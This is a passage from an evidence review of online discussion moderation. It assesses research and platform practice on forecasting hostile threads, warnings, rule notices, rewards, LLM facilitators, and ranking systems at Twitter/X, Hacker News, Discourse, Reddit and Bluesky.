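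Alerts that are usually wrong can still help a moderator decide what to read first. In the illustrative example, one in 15 flagged threads would derail, compared with one in 50 threads overall. But locking every flagged thread would shut down 1,960 civil discussions to prevent at most 140 attacks.

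## Do warnings, prompts and rewards change how people behave?

Some of these measures change behaviour. In large randomised experiments, people posted more acceptable material when a community showed them its rules. There is much less evidence that warning people about a tense conversation helps, and several attempts to remind or persuade people to be civil had no detectable effect. Almost none of these trials used conversation structure to decide when to act.

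### A ranked list for Wikipedia's moderators

A forecast prevents a quarrel only if a moderator is willing to step in before anyone breaks a rule. Schluger, Chang and colleagues interviewed nine Wikipedia administrators for *Proactive Moderation of Online Discussions* (2022). Administrators are volunteers whom other editors elect to hold powers such as blocking accounts.

The Wikipedia administrators already tried to prevent quarrels informally, because the site's guidelines forbid sanctions before an offence. Some joined the discussion as ordinary participants and steered it back to the article. Others left a single neutral comment that addressed each side's concerns, or reminded everyone to criticise the content and not the editors. One administrator had largely stopped doing this, because people assume that an administrator who appears in a discussion is preparing to punish them.

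Five of the nine judged the risk from what people wrote and how they wrote it. The other four relied only on facts about the discussion and its participants, such as the heading, the number of people involved, their usernames and their experience on the site. Of these facts, only the number of people comes close to describing conversation structure.

The moderators' main difficulty was keeping up with discussions. One moderator knew of about 60 that were always at risk, and otherwise skipped around hoping to notice trouble. Wikipedia's software offered no easy way to follow a single discussion.

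Schluger and colleagues built a prototype to help with this. It ran CRAFT, the 2019 forecasting model, on live discussions from eight contentious talk pages, including those on Donald Trump and global warming. It ranked the discussions by a risk score based on their text, with an arrow to show whether the latest comment had raised or lowered the risk. Five administrators said the score and the arrow would help them find discussions worth watching. Three also wanted to know how old each discussion was, since a quarrel with no new comments for days is probably over.

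Five wanted information about the participants, such as their past activity. Schluger and colleagues advise against building profiles from people's past scores. A model's mistakes tend to harm marginalised groups most, and keeping a permanent record of scores would repeat those mistakes.

One administrator would trust a tool to point out a heated discussion, but not to recommend blocking somebody. Several wanted to know who had started the trouble. It can be someone who stays polite while pressing their point of view until another person loses their temper, which Wikipedia's editors call "civil POV pushing". CRAFT can't distinguish the person who provoked a quarrel from the person who was provoked. Some administrators also disagreed with a high score because they expected the angry editor to leave Wikipedia instead of replying. If the editor did leave, a test of the forecast would count the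 score as a false alarm, even though the community had lost a member.

The administrators used the prototype only during interviews of about an hour, so the study can't show whether it would prevent any attacks.

### Warning people while they write

In *Thread With Caution*, Chang, Schluger and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2022) showed forecasts to the people in the conversation. Their browser extension, ConvoWizard, activated when someone pressed "reply" on ChangeMyView, the Reddit debating community. It ran CRAFT on the conversation so far and displayed a red warning if the estimated risk was above 0.55. While the person typed, it reran CRAFT every five seconds with the draft included and showed whether the draft seemed to raise or lower the tension. Both kinds of warning were based on text.

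In the first stage, 47 people used the full tool for 30 days and answered a survey. Only 14 people finished the second stage, a 60-day experiment in which the program decided at random, for each ChangeMyView post, whether to show a participant its warnings. Chang and colleagues then matched each reply written with warnings to one that the same person wrote without them at the same level of risk, which gave 334 pairs.

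| | Warnings off | Warnings on |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent on a reply, tense conversations | 174 seconds | 190 seconds |
| Time spent on a reply, calm conversations | 124 seconds | 133 seconds |
| Replies in a formal style, tense conversations | 81.8% | 87.1% |
| Replies in a formal style, calm conversations | 92.8% | 92.1% |
| Sentences that were questions, tense conversations | 15.3% | 20.4% |
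| Sentences that were questions, calm conversations | 11.6% | 14.3% |

Chang and colleagues take it as a sign that people were reacting to the warnings that the differences were statistically significant in tense conversations but not in calm ones. That seems fair for formality, but the evidence on time is weaker. People spent 9% longer on replies in tense conversations, but they also spent 7% longer in calm ones, where there was no warning about the conversation. The tests also treat the replies as independent, although the same few people wrote many of them.

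As people wrote, CRAFT's estimate of their draft's risk tended to rise slightly without warnings (a correlation of 0.05 with time) and fall slightly with them (−0.06). Both correlations are tiny, and people could see the score that was used to measure them. One participant kept rewording a reply until the orange colour went away, and another avoided the word "you" whether or not the message was confrontational. A lower score may therefore mean only that people had learned which wording CRAFT rates as risky.

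In the survey, 54% said the warnings had stopped them from posting something they would have regretted. But 62% said false alarms were a common problem. False alarms were also common in the later tests of CRAFT. Nearly half wanted the tool to explain itself better. One participant stopped paying much attention to it because its verdict on a draft kept changing.

Chang and colleagues measured only their own participants' drafts, so the experiment doesn't show whether anyone else in these conversations became more civil, or whether fewer of the conversations ended in attacks. The participants were volunteers with a history on ChangeMyView, and probably cared more about civility than most. Each wrote some replies with warnings and some without, so habits picked up from the warnings could have carried over to the other replies and hidden part of the effect.

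### Showing people the rules

Much larger experiments have tested a simpler idea, telling people the rules before they post. In *Posting Rules in Science Discussions Prevents Problems & Increases Participation*, Matias (2016) worked with the moderators of r/science, which then had 13.5 million subscribers. For 29 days, a program posted a notice at the top of discussions chosen at random from 2,190, regardless of their text or structure. The notice listed the kinds of comments that moderators would remove, including jokes, abuse and medical advice, and mentioned that there were 1,200 moderators. The moderators arranged not to know which discussions had the notice, so it couldn't influence what they removed.

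Pacific Standard's *A Simple Way to Reduce Harassment in Online Discussion Groups* reports that without a notice about the rules, a first-time commenter had a 52.5% chance of following them. The notice raised this by about 8 percentage points. It also increased the number of comments from newcomers by 70% on average, which is evidence against the worry that strict rules scare people away.

Together, these results could mean more work for moderators. Of 100 newcomer comments posted without the notice, about 53 would be acceptable and 47 would break the rules. With the notice, there would be 170 comments, of which about 103 would be acceptable and 67 would break the rules. The number of acceptable comments would nearly double, but the number to remove would rise by about 40%.

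Matias can't tell whether the notice changed how people behaved or attracted people who would have followed the rules anyway. The results also cover every kind of removed comment, so they don't show how much harassment the notice prevented.

Reddit's Post Guidance checks drafts for text patterns that moderators have chosen, and can block a post until it complies. For example, it can block an AskReddit post whose title doesn't end with a question mark. Horta Ribeiro, West and colleagues tested it in 33 communities in the summer of 2023 (*Post Guidance for Online Communities*, 2024). They randomly gave the feature to about half of 97,616 people and followed each person for 28 days.

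| | Without Post Guidance | With Post Guidance |
|---|---|---|
| People | 48,793 | 48,823 |
| Posts started | 85,421 | 80,593 |
| Posts submitted | 53,500 | 46,522 |
| Posts that stayed up | 23,268 | 24,527 |

People with Post Guidance submitted 13% fewer posts, but the number of their posts that stayed up was an estimated 5.8% higher. The 95% confidence interval for that increase is 0.6% to 11.2%, so the true gain could be very small. Judging by the counts, Post Guidance prevented about 8,200 posts that would have been removed and added about 1,260 that stayed up.

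The effect on moderators' work was mixed. AutoModerator removed 35% fewer contributions from people with Post Guidance, and other users reported 9% fewer of their posts, but human moderators removed about as many as before. Among people who submitted a post, moderators removed 18% more from those with Post Guidance. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suspect that some people learned from the message which word had caused the problem, disguised it, and so got past AutoModerator as well. The 18% figure is less reliable than the main results, because Post Guidance affected who went on to post.

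Posts by people with Post Guidance received 29% more comments and 36% more upvotes than posts by people without it. The two groups' posts competed for attention, so the gains would probably shrink if everyone had the feature. People with Post Guidance didn't come back to the community more often, and newcomers benefited no more than regulars. The study measured whether posts complied with the rules, which cover details such as a missing question mark as well as insults, so it provides little evidence about civility. Two of the four researchers worked at Reddit during the study.

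### When reminders and talks don't work

General appeals for civility have done worse. *Promoting civil discourse on social media using nudges* (Celadin, Panizza and Capraro, 2024) tested seven opening messages with a simulated newsfeed shown to 4,081 people. Some messages described how other people behave, while others encouraged empathy or reflection. None significantly changed how people engaged with harmful content.

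*Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment* (Oswald, Schulz and Lorenz-Spreen, 2025) reports an experiment that assigned 520 Americans to six private Reddit communities to discuss politics for four weeks. In two of the communities, everyone received reminders to stay civil, respectful and on topic. Comments there were no less toxic than in the two control communities. But toxicity was very low everywhere, averaging 0.11 on Perspective's scale of 0 to 1, so there was little toxicity to reduce. With only two communities in each group, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect.

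The notice in r/science had more violations to prevent, since nearly half of newcomers' comments broke the rules. It was also specific, and moderators enforced the rules it stated. Oswald and colleagues think their reminders might have worked better with enforcement.

Talking to people after they misbehave hasn't helped much either. In *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) invited people who had recently posted toxic comments in seven large Reddit communities to talk with a chatbot. The experiment included 893 people, selected by the text of their comments. Over the following month, their toxic behaviour didn't differ significantly from that of a control group. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports two randomised trials with 200,000 users of Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours. Hiding offensive content affected what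 people saw but not how they behaved.

Kernell and Noh (2026) report a more encouraging result from South Korea in *The AI Referee*. They studied 39 million comments on Naver News from before and after the site introduced two automated systems for flagging uncivil language, which were also triggered by text. The share of uncivil comments fell significantly. This wasn't a randomised experiment, so changes in the news or in who was commenting could explain some of the fall.

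### Upvotes, awards and payments

Moderators can also encourage behaviour they want to see more of. Lambert, Saha and Chandrasekharan (2024), in *Does Positive Reinforcement Work?*, looked at what people posted on Reddit after an earlier post had done well, using data from 100 communities between May and September 2020. They compared two rewards with no reward: a score in the top quarter for the community that month, and "gold", a paid award that Reddit has since dropped. Readers gave both rewards, so neither conversation structure nor a text classifier triggered them.

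Lambert and colleagues matched rewarded people with others in the same community who had similar records of posting, scores and removals, then compared how each group's behaviour changed over the next two weeks. After a highly upvoted post, people's later posts scored 57% higher than expected. They posted 2.2% more per day, and their rate of removed posts was 2.6% lower. These effects are small compared with the ordinary variation between people (0.14, 0.04 and 0.02 standard deviations). Gold raised later scores by 19%, but most of its effects had disappeared within two weeks.

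Matching can't rule out that the rewarded people were already changing. Someone who has just worked out what a community likes will get more upvotes on both this post and the next, even if the votes have no effect on them. Lambert and colleagues also couldn't see when the votes arrived or whether the writer noticed them. The large increase in scores is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, and the changes in posting and removals were slight.

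Newer accounts had larger increases in posting and larger drops in removals, so moderators with little time might do the most good by welcoming newcomers. Lambert and colleagues also suggest that feeds could prioritize writers who haven't received any approval lately. A program could do this from votes alone, but the study didn't test this approach.

Oswald and colleagues tested a reward by paying people in two of their communities $2 for each day they wrote at least one serious comment. Participation became more equal, as measured by the Gini coefficient, but the effect was limited for such a strong incentive. Comments didn't become less toxic. Everyone in those communities got the same offer, however much they usually wrote, so the experiment didn't test a reward triggered by participation patterns.

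The same study suggests why equal participation is hard to achieve. People who never commented tended to see the discussions as more toxic and less constructive, but among those who did comment, people who saw the discussions this way wrote more. Rewards for posting may therefore do little to get silent members to comment if they dislike the atmosphere.

### Language models as editors and facilitators

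Language models can offer more specific help than a warning. In an experiment described by The Decoder, 1,574 people with different views on gun control discussed the subject in an online chat. Before people sent their messages, GPT-3, an early large language model, suggested more considerate wording based on the text. People accepted two-thirds of the suggestions. The site reports that the results supported the researchers' idea that chatbots could improve debate.

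Rewording can also affect whom people choose to talk to. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) reports an experiment in which people talked in groups of three or four for four three-minute rounds and could switch groups between rounds. In some sessions, AI suggested messages, and the study found that this help can reduce people's tendency to separate by opinion. Conversation structure, here meaning who talked with whom, was again an outcome. The participants were strangers who talked for only twelve minutes, so the result may not hold in a forum whose members have known each other for years.

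Other systems take part in the discussion. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) reports two randomised experiments in which 1,786 and 2,611 people discussed the use of AI in healthcare for ten minutes. At set intervals, a bot used the text of the discussion to introduce arguments that nobody had made yet. This broadened the range of arguments, even when people knew that the bot was an AI.

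The facilitator in *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026) comes closer to using structure. It steps in mainly when someone seems to be left out, when people are confused or when the discussion stalls. In live tests, it led 462 discussions, and another language model following instructions written by experts led 432. The new facilitator took 4.0 turns per discussion instead of 5.3 and used 29% fewer words. Participants described it as patient and neutral, while some complained that the other model focused on only one or two people.

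Whether a participant is left out or a discussion stalls depends partly on who has spoken and when. But the facilitator is a language model that can also use what people have written, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of structure. The test also compared two facilitators only with each other, so it can't show how either compares with having no facilitator.

### Would a prompt based on structure work?

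We found no randomised trial in which conversation structure alone triggered a warning, prompt or reward. *Opportunities and Barriers for AI Feedback on Meeting Inclusion in Socioorganizational Teams* (2026) examines a related idea in meetings rather than an online community. An AI agent talked to team members about inclusion before they met, and they reported that it influenced how they took part. The study also found a moderate difference in how speaking time was shared, but it included only seven groups.

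A randomized trial on a forum would be simple to design. Whenever two people had replied to each other, for example, six times in a row, the software would choose at random whether to show them a short message, such as a suggestion to let others join in. Researchers would then compare how often personal attacks followed with and without the message, and whether people finished useful conversations and came back to the forum. The last two measures are needed because a prompt could reduce attacks by silencing everybody.

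The trial would have to be large. In the earlier illustration, 6.7% of flagged threads turned hostile. If a prompt cut this by a quarter, to 5%, researchers would need about 3,100 flagged threads with the prompt and 3,100 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Since the illustrative detector flagged 21% of threads, the forum would need roughly 30,000 threads in total. Most small forums could not supply that many, but a large site or a group of forums that share the same software could. Some forum software already prompts people who post very often in one thread, so part of the software needed for such a trial exists.

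## Which sites already moderate by structure or behaviour?

Twitter, Hacker News, Discourse, Reddit and Bluesky have all used reply patterns, follows, votes or account histories to decide what people see or which prompts they get. Only some of these signals count as conversation structure, because many describe how a person behaves across the whole site or how a community regards them. Nearly all the reported results come from the companies that run the systems.

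### Twitter ranks replies by behaviour

In May 2018 Twitter announced that an account's behaviour would affect where its posts appeared in conversations and search results. The company wanted to deal with posts that other users found disruptive but that broke no rule. By its count, fewer than 1% of accounts made up most of those reported for abuse, and much of what people reported was allowed. Twitter left such posts up, but to see them readers had to click "Show more replies" in a conversation or choose to see everything in their search settings.

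Twitter described most of its signals as "not visible externally" and gave only a few examples. Some concerned the account alone, such as an unconfirmed email address. Others counted against an account for how it dealt with people, such as repeatedly mentioning those who didn't follow it or behaving in a way that suggested a coordinated attack. Twitter also looked at how accounts were connected to rule-breakers.

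Carlos Monje told a US Senate subcommittee on Twitter's behalf that Twitter could rank a reply higher if the original poster had answered it, or if the reader followed the person who wrote the reply (*Testimony of Carlos Monje*, 2019). The first of these signals rewards a simple form of reciprocity.

Mentioning people who don't follow you is a plausible warning sign, since Saveski and colleagues found more toxicity in replies between strangers. But most replies between strangers in their data weren't toxic, so this signal needs to be combined with others. Monje said that Twitter combined thousands of signals so that no single one would determine the ranking.

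In early tests, Twitter received 8% fewer abuse reports from conversations and 4% fewer from search. It didn't say how many people took part, how long the tests lasted or what it compared them with. The figures don't show that people wrote less abuse. If a site hides a hostile reply, fewer people see it and fewer report it, even if its writer carries on as before. Twitter concluded only that fewer people were seeing tweets that spoiled their experience. It warned of false positives, but didn't publish how many acceptable replies it had hidden.

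### The 600,000 accounts

A large batch of false positives became public within three months. In July 2018, Vice News reported that some politicians were missing from the drop-down suggestions when people typed their names into Twitter's search box, according to the Associated Press' *Twitter CEO says ‘shadow ban’ not impartial* (2018). Republicans accused Twitter of "shadow banning", which usually means hiding people's posts without telling them. The fact-checking site PolitiFact quotes Twitter's product lead, Kayvon Beykpour, admitting on 25 July that the company's use of behaviour signals in search had caused the problem.

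Jack Dorsey, then Twitter's chief executive, explained the error to Congress on 5 September in his opening statement, which is recorded in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Twitter* (2019). Twitter's software had filtered about 600,000 accounts, including those of some members of Congress, because one of its signals was the behaviour of an account's followers. An account could therefore disappear from the suggestions even if its owner had behaved well. Dorsey said Twitter had decided this "wasn't fair" and had corrected it.

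Committee members disagreed about what the error meant. Mike Doyle, a Democrat, pointed out that the filter had affected 600,000 people around the world because of their followers, and Dorsey agreed that it had never targeted conservatives. Joe Barton, a Republican, asked how many of the affected politicians belonged to each party. Dorsey didn't know, but agreed that the result "was not impartial". When Barton took this to mean that more Republicans than Democrats had been affected, Dorsey replied, "I didn't say that." The Associated Press reported that Dorsey agreed the impact was not impartial along party lines, which goes further than the transcript.

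Monje supplied some of the missing numbers the following April. The error had affected 53 accounts of US politicians, or about 0.009% of the total. Ten belonged to Republican members of Congress, and the rest were connected with campaigns and candidates across the political spectrum. Monje's wording suggests that no Democratic member of Congress was affected.

Doyle and Barton could both have been right. A filter that ignores party can still affect one party more if that party's politicians attract more followers whose behaviour the software marks down. Ten accounts are too few to establish such a pattern, but they show why a company has to check a filter's results as well as its inputs.

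Twitter did check results, and Monje reported that tweets by Democrats and Republicans in Congress received similar numbers of views in February and March 2019, after adjustment for followers and other factors. But Twitter had removed the faulty signal months earlier, and the check measured views of tweets, while the original complaint was about search suggestions.

The two accounts also differ on what the error affected. Dorsey said it had affected both the suggestions and the "latest" search results, whereas Monje said it had affected only the suggestions. The difference matters because a missing suggestion makes an account harder to find, while a filter on search results can hide the account's posts.

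Michael Burgess, another Republican on the committee, asked whether Twitter would have fixed the problem if nobody had complained. Dorsey called this a fair point and said that Twitter sometimes had to release a system to see what happened, because it couldn't test every outcome beforehand. Monje said that Twitter had solved the problem within 24 hours, but that was counted from when the company identified it, not from when the filtering began. Most of the affected accounts had nothing to do with politics, and reporters were much less likely to search for the name of an amateur baker, for example, than for a congressman's.

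Monje called the behavioural approach "a robust defense against bias" because it acts on conduct instead of language or opinions. The argument has some force because text classifiers do penalise certain dialects. But the follower signal depended on the conduct of a person's followers, whom that person had not chosen and mostly could not control.

### How X treats replies now

X, formerly Twitter, still uses follows and replies to rank posts. In July 2026 it began prioritizing replies from people the reader follows (Moon, 2026, *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow*).

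X now publishes much of its ranking code. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick describes a version from December 2026 after reading it with help from Anthropic's AI model Claude. X predicts how likely people are to respond to a post in various ways, multiplies each probability by the points assigned to that response, and adds the results. A like is worth 0.708 points, and a reply between two people who follow each other is worth 20. A 1% chance of such a reply therefore adds about as much to a post's score as a 28% chance of a like.

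X also labels some replies as spam, for example when someone answers a stranger's post within seconds. By Mick's reading of the code, the label lasts 30 days, but the latest version doesn't apply it when someone answers a person who replied to them. A week earlier, this exemption didn't cover ordinary back-and-forth.

Rewarding replies encourages people to write posts that fish for them. X has a label for such posts too, and posts with it are supposed to get no points for predicted replies. Mick couldn't confirm that this rule was active, because one of the switches that control it isn't in the public code. The code also isn't evidence of whether any of these rules have made conversations on X more civil.

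### Hacker News and its overheated discussions

Hacker News, a site where people share and discuss links about technology, has software that pushes a post down the front page when its discussion seems to be turning into a quarrel. The site's moderators have confirmed that they use this software, which they call the "flamewar detector" or the "overheated-discussion detector", and that they sometimes overrule it.

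In a comment from about 2020, a moderator who posts as dang told users that a post had set off the detector. According to dang, the moderators review the posts it affects and switch it off for threads that aren't quarrels, as they had done in this case. Because the software acts before a person checks, it keeps a real quarrel off the front page while the moderators are asleep, but a good discussion can lose readers before anyone restores it.

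Most accounts of how the detector works are guesses. Users who replied to dang suggested it might measure the depth of comment branches, the number of comments per hour, or the ratio of comments to upvotes. One recalled a penalty for posts with more comments than upvotes and thought it strange, since some people comment often and hardly ever vote.

Fisher's *How Hacker News stays interesting* (January 2019) mentions the same rule. It describes how an essay about the writer's parents, who believe the Earth is flat, suddenly fell to 26th place after about an hour at the top of the site. The moderators told Fisher that one of them had put a penalty on the post, that the detector had then gone off, and that users had flagged it. Fisher adds that the detector "is said to" react when a post has more comments than points. The essay had 211 comments and 173 points, which fits the rule but doesn't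 confirm it, because the moderator's penalty or the users' flags could also have caused the fall.

If the rule is real, it would need human supervision. A post that asks for advice can attract a hundred useful answers from people who never think to upvote the question, and comparing comments with votes can't distinguish it from a post with a hundred insults below it. The moderators' statements don't include how often they switch the detector off, which would give some idea of its precision.

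Fisher saw the demotion as closer to curation than to censorship, partly because the moderators had explained it politely and partly because anyone could see it on the front page. Several comments had been mean, including some that attacked Fisher for writing about the parents at all, so Fisher had some reason to be glad that fewer people were joining in.

### Discourse prompts people who post a lot

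Discourse, the forum software, uses conversation structure more directly. Its public code contains three prompts that can appear while someone is writing a reply, and none depends on the reply's text.

- **Several replies in a row.** The software looks at the latest posts in the topic from the past day. If the person now writing wrote all of them, it suggests putting several answers into one post.
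- **Dominating a topic.** In a topic that is already fairly long, the software works out the person's share of the posts. Above a set percentage, it suggests giving others room to speak. The person who started the topic doesn't get this prompt.
- **Answering the same person repeatedly.** If someone's last few replies in a topic with several participants all went to the person they are answering now, the software suggests involving others or moving to a private message.

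On the baking forum, B might get the third prompt after answering A several times while C, D and others waited for a turn. The prompt would appear whether B was insulting A or explaining how to use an oven thermometer. B could ignore it and post anyway, so a false positive would irritate B only briefly. The software records that it has shown a prompt, so B won't see the same one again in that topic.

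Forum administrators can change the thresholds. People who start a topic are exempt, which is sensible because someone who asks a question has good reason to reply to everyone who tries to help. The exemption does not cover a volunteer who answers most of the questions in somebody else's topic.

These prompts closely resemble the one proposed for a trial in the previous section. Without such a trial, we don't know whether they prevent quarrels, make discussions more equal, or simply annoy people who write a lot.

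### Reddit's Crowd Control

Reddit's Crowd Control is meant for communities that suddenly attract a crowd of outsiders, for example when one of their posts becomes popular across the site. It collapses certain people's comments, so that readers must click to see them. Reddit's help pages describe three levels for comments:

| Level | Whose comments it collapses |
|---|---|
| Lenient | People with negative karma in the community |
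| Moderate | The above, and new users |
| Strict | All of the above, and people who haven't joined the community |

Volunteer moderators choose Crowd Control's level and can change it for a single post. They can also have it hold comments for review instead of collapsing them, and they can restore comments it collapsed by mistake.

Crowd Control uses a person's membership and reputation, not who replied to whom, so it isn't based on conversation structure. The GitHub results of Rahman and colleagues give some support for paying attention to outsiders.

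The stricter levels would still hide many acceptable comments. If a community collapsed all comments from newcomers like those in the r/science experiment, roughly half of the hidden comments would be acceptable. That may be reasonable during a one-day invasion but a poor way to treat newcomers the rest of the year.

### Bluesky's tests

Bluesky, a microblogging site similar to Twitter, has tried to change how it ranks replies and how people come to write them. It had earlier made "hot" replies, meaning recent ones with more likes than others, appear first by default. Many users disliked that change, according to heise online's *New Bluesky update*.

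Bluesky's *Progress Update* (2025), published on 31 October, describes several tests and plans. The one closest to conversation structure is a map of "social neighborhoods", which are the people someone already interacts with or would probably enjoy knowing. Bluesky wants to show replies from people near a user's neighbourhood first, because it thinks familiar people misunderstand each other less. The Twitter finding about strangers fits this theory, but it can't show whether placing strangers' replies lower on the page makes anyone more polite.

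Bluesky also planned to test private "dislikes". These would mainly affect what the person who clicked the button saw, but could also slightly affect how replies were ranked for others in the same neighbourhood. In a third test, pressing the reply button under an original post would open the whole thread before the reply box, so that people might read what others had already said. This change needs no prediction about anyone, so it can't wrongly flag a person.

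At the same time, Bluesky introduced a model that detects replies that are toxic, spammy, off-topic or in bad faith, and lowers their visibility. The descriptions don't list the model's inputs, but toxicity and relevance depend mainly on the text. The follow graph affects how toxic replies are displayed, since readers need an extra click to see them unless they follow the person who wrote them.

Bluesky (2026) has since reported that daily reports of antisocial behaviour dropped by about 79% after the new detection began. This is a much larger drop than Twitter's 8%, but the two figures cover different kinds of reports, and neither company described a control group. Bluesky was also changing other things at the time. It introduced new community guidelines in October and a new system of penalties in November. During 2025 it expanded its menu for reporting posts from 6 broad categories to 39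 specific ones, and had to fit older reports of "anti-social behavior" into the new categories.

Reports of all kinds also fell, by 50.9% per 1,000 monthly users from January to December. Bluesky partly attributes this to a backlog at the start of the year and to more staff working on spam. The 79% fall soon after the change to the site is still large enough to suggest that hiding toxic replies reduced complaints. As with Twitter, it doesn't show that people wrote fewer toxic replies.

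Bluesky's January 2026 report gives no results for social neighbourhoods, dislikes or the new reply button. The only test with published success is therefore the one that depends least on conversation structure.

### How much outsiders can check

People outside these companies can inspect some systems much more closely than others.

| System | What is public about the rule | What an affected person can find out |
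|---|---|---|
| Twitter in 2018 | A few examples of signals | Where their replies and name appear, but not why |
| X in 2026 | Much of the code and the points for each response | Which labels X has applied to their account or posts |
| Hacker News | That the detector exists | That a post has dropped, and the reason if a moderator explains it |
| Discourse | The full code | That they have received a prompt, and why |
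| Reddit's Crowd Control | The types of account at each level | That a comment appears collapsed |
| Bluesky | A general description | That a reply is behind an extra click |

Discourse is the easiest to check, because anyone can install the software, write three replies in a row and see what happens. A particular forum's chosen thresholds aren't in the public code, but people can often work them out by using the forum.

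X publishes more about how it ranks and filters posts than it used to. When Twitter first released ranking code in 2023, New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics (CSMaP) found that it lacked key parameters, model weights and data. The August 2026 release was 10 to 15 times larger and included the weights given to different signals, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. People who have posted at least ten times in the past month can also download a file that shows whether X has applied any labels to their account or posts. A file like this might have alerted some of the 600,000 people affected by a filter in 2018, who had no easy way of knowing about it.

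X says it wants people to be able to see for themselves whether it limits their reach and whether the system is fair, as quoted in Hutchinson's *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* (2026). The labels help with the first, but judging fairness would require data on everyone else. Several Slashdot commenters objected that outsiders can't confirm that the published code is the code X runs. Elon Musk, X's owner, had promised in July to invite third parties to check this, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). Even an honest release goes out of date quickly because platforms often adjust their weights, as the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University noted of the 2023 code.

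Bluesky has published less about its ranking rules, but outsiders can study much of what happens on the network, and academics have run experiments with their own feeds. Queen Mary University of London describes a large study of the lists that Bluesky users share to block other accounts. Blocking affected the visibility of more than 90% of the site's content, far more than the company's own moderation did. The blocked accounts tended to be among the most active, popular and toxic, and blocking had little effect on their later activity. Outsiders could not study dislikes the same way, because Bluesky keeps them private.

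## Does changing what people see first improve conversation?

Ranking clearly changes what people read, and it can slightly change how they feel about their political opponents. The largest experiments haven't shown that it makes conversations more civil or more helpful. These experiments are still better evidence than the drops in complaints that Twitter and Bluesky reported, because researchers randomly assigned the rankings. Nearly all of them changed feeds, the lists of posts people scroll through, not just the order of comments in a thread.

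### A feed that turns down frequent posters

One experiment on Bluesky came fairly close to testing a participation pattern. Brady, Doyle and colleagues (2026), in *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, recruited 2,000 Democrats and Republicans who already used the site, which lets outsiders build their own feeds. For eight weeks around the 2024 US presidential election, each person had one of three feeds, chosen at random:

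- A chronological feed, with the newest posts first.
- An engagement-based feed, which favoured posts the person was likely to respond to, much as X and Facebook do.
- A "diversified extremity" feed, which also predicted engagement but then moved some posts up or down.

Both of the ranked feeds started with the posts that had drawn the most engagement on Bluesky over the past day and week, and picked out those most similar to posts the person had engaged with before. The diversified feed then adjusted the rank of "civic" posts, meaning those about politics or social issues, using this score:

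score = α × P(toxic) + β × P(constructive) + γ × (super-poster)

The two probabilities came from Perspective's analysis of the text. The last term, super-posting, applied to anyone who had posted more than five times in 24 hours, a limit meant to catch the most active 1% of users. Toxicity and super-posting lowered a post's score, and constructiveness raised it. The feed ranked everything else, such as pictures of cats, by expected engagement alone.

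The super-poster rule is a crude measure of participation because it counts a person's posts across the whole site, so it can't distinguish someone who dominates one argument from someone who joins six. The count resets each day because the aim was to stop people from dominating a conversation on a given day, not to punish regulars.

The other two terms depend on wording. Penalising toxic text is a top-down decision about content, although Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) quotes Brady as saying the team was "not making any kind of top-down decision about content itself".

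It is hard to tell how much each term mattered, because nobody had a feed with only the super-poster penalty. An earlier pilot without this penalty gives some idea of how small the text-based adjustment could be. Brady and colleagues set α to 0.965 and β to 1.02, averaged them in proportion to the two probabilities, and multiplied the result by the natural logarithm of the post's likes. At those settings, a post that scored 0.8 for toxicity and 0.1 for constructiveness would need about 1,360 likes to rank equally with a post that had the opposite scores and 1,000 likes. The study's supplement gives no value for γ, so the same calculation isn't possible for the super-poster penalty.

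Penalising frequent posters also had a drawback. These users posted more toxic material overall, but their posts scored higher for constructiveness, averaging 0.19 in the diversified feed against 0.15 for other users' posts. The diversified feed ended up with slightly less constructive material than the engagement-based one, even though its formula rewarded constructiveness.

Brady and colleagues think the super-poster penalty was partly responsible. They also found that about 10% of the posts classified as constructive expressed moral outrage, which the engagement-based feed tended to promote.

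### What the new feed changed

The engagement-based feed showed people more moral outrage, toxicity and politics than the chronological feed did. Outrage and political content increased most, by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it, according to Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*. The diversified feed showed less of all three than the engagement-based feed, which isn't surprising for an algorithm designed to push toxic posts down. In the published reviews of Brady and colleagues' study, one reviewer called this part of the experiment almost a check that the software worked.

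One result supports using the follow graph. Posts from outside a person's network were consistently more toxic than posts from inside it. At the peak, 15.8% of outside posts were toxic, compared with 10.0% of inside posts. Saveski and colleagues also found more toxicity in replies between strangers. But the outside posts were in the feed because they were popular across the site, so either their popularity or the lack of a connection could explain the difference.

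The study measured perceived norms by asking participants each week how appropriate other people on Bluesky would find it to post toxic political content, on a scale from −50 to 50. People with the engagement-based feed gave ratings about five points lower than people with the chronological feed, even though they saw more toxic posts. They underestimated how much toxicity others would accept. Before the election, people with the diversified feed gave ratings 3.4 points higher than people with the engagement-based feed, and their ratings were closer to what participants themselves thought acceptable. After the election, the gap was 3.1 points and no longer statistically significant.

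Brady's explanation, reported by Kellogg Insight, is that toxic posts often draw objections, and readers who see the fighting conclude that the community disapproves. If so, a site that hides insults may also hide the evidence that its members dislike them. More accurate perceptions don't necessarily help civility either, since the diversified feed led people to think, correctly, that others were more tolerant of toxic posts. The evidence for this effect is fairly weak. The reviewer questioned the decision not to correct the main tests for multiple comparisons, and the result before the election (p = 0.027) might not remain significant after correction.

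The diversified feed didn't detectably change people's estimates of what share of Bluesky content was toxic. With all three feeds, people overestimated that share by roughly 30 percentage points.

People with the engagement-based feed thought their network was more hostile to the other party than people with the chronological feed did, particularly after the election. None of the feeds detectably changed how extreme people's own views were on six issues, including abortion and gun control.

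After the election, people with the diversified feed said they enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the engagement-based feed did, and they logged in about as often. This is some evidence against the common worry that a calmer feed will bore people, but all participants had agreed to log in twice a day, so a loss of interest would have been harder to detect.

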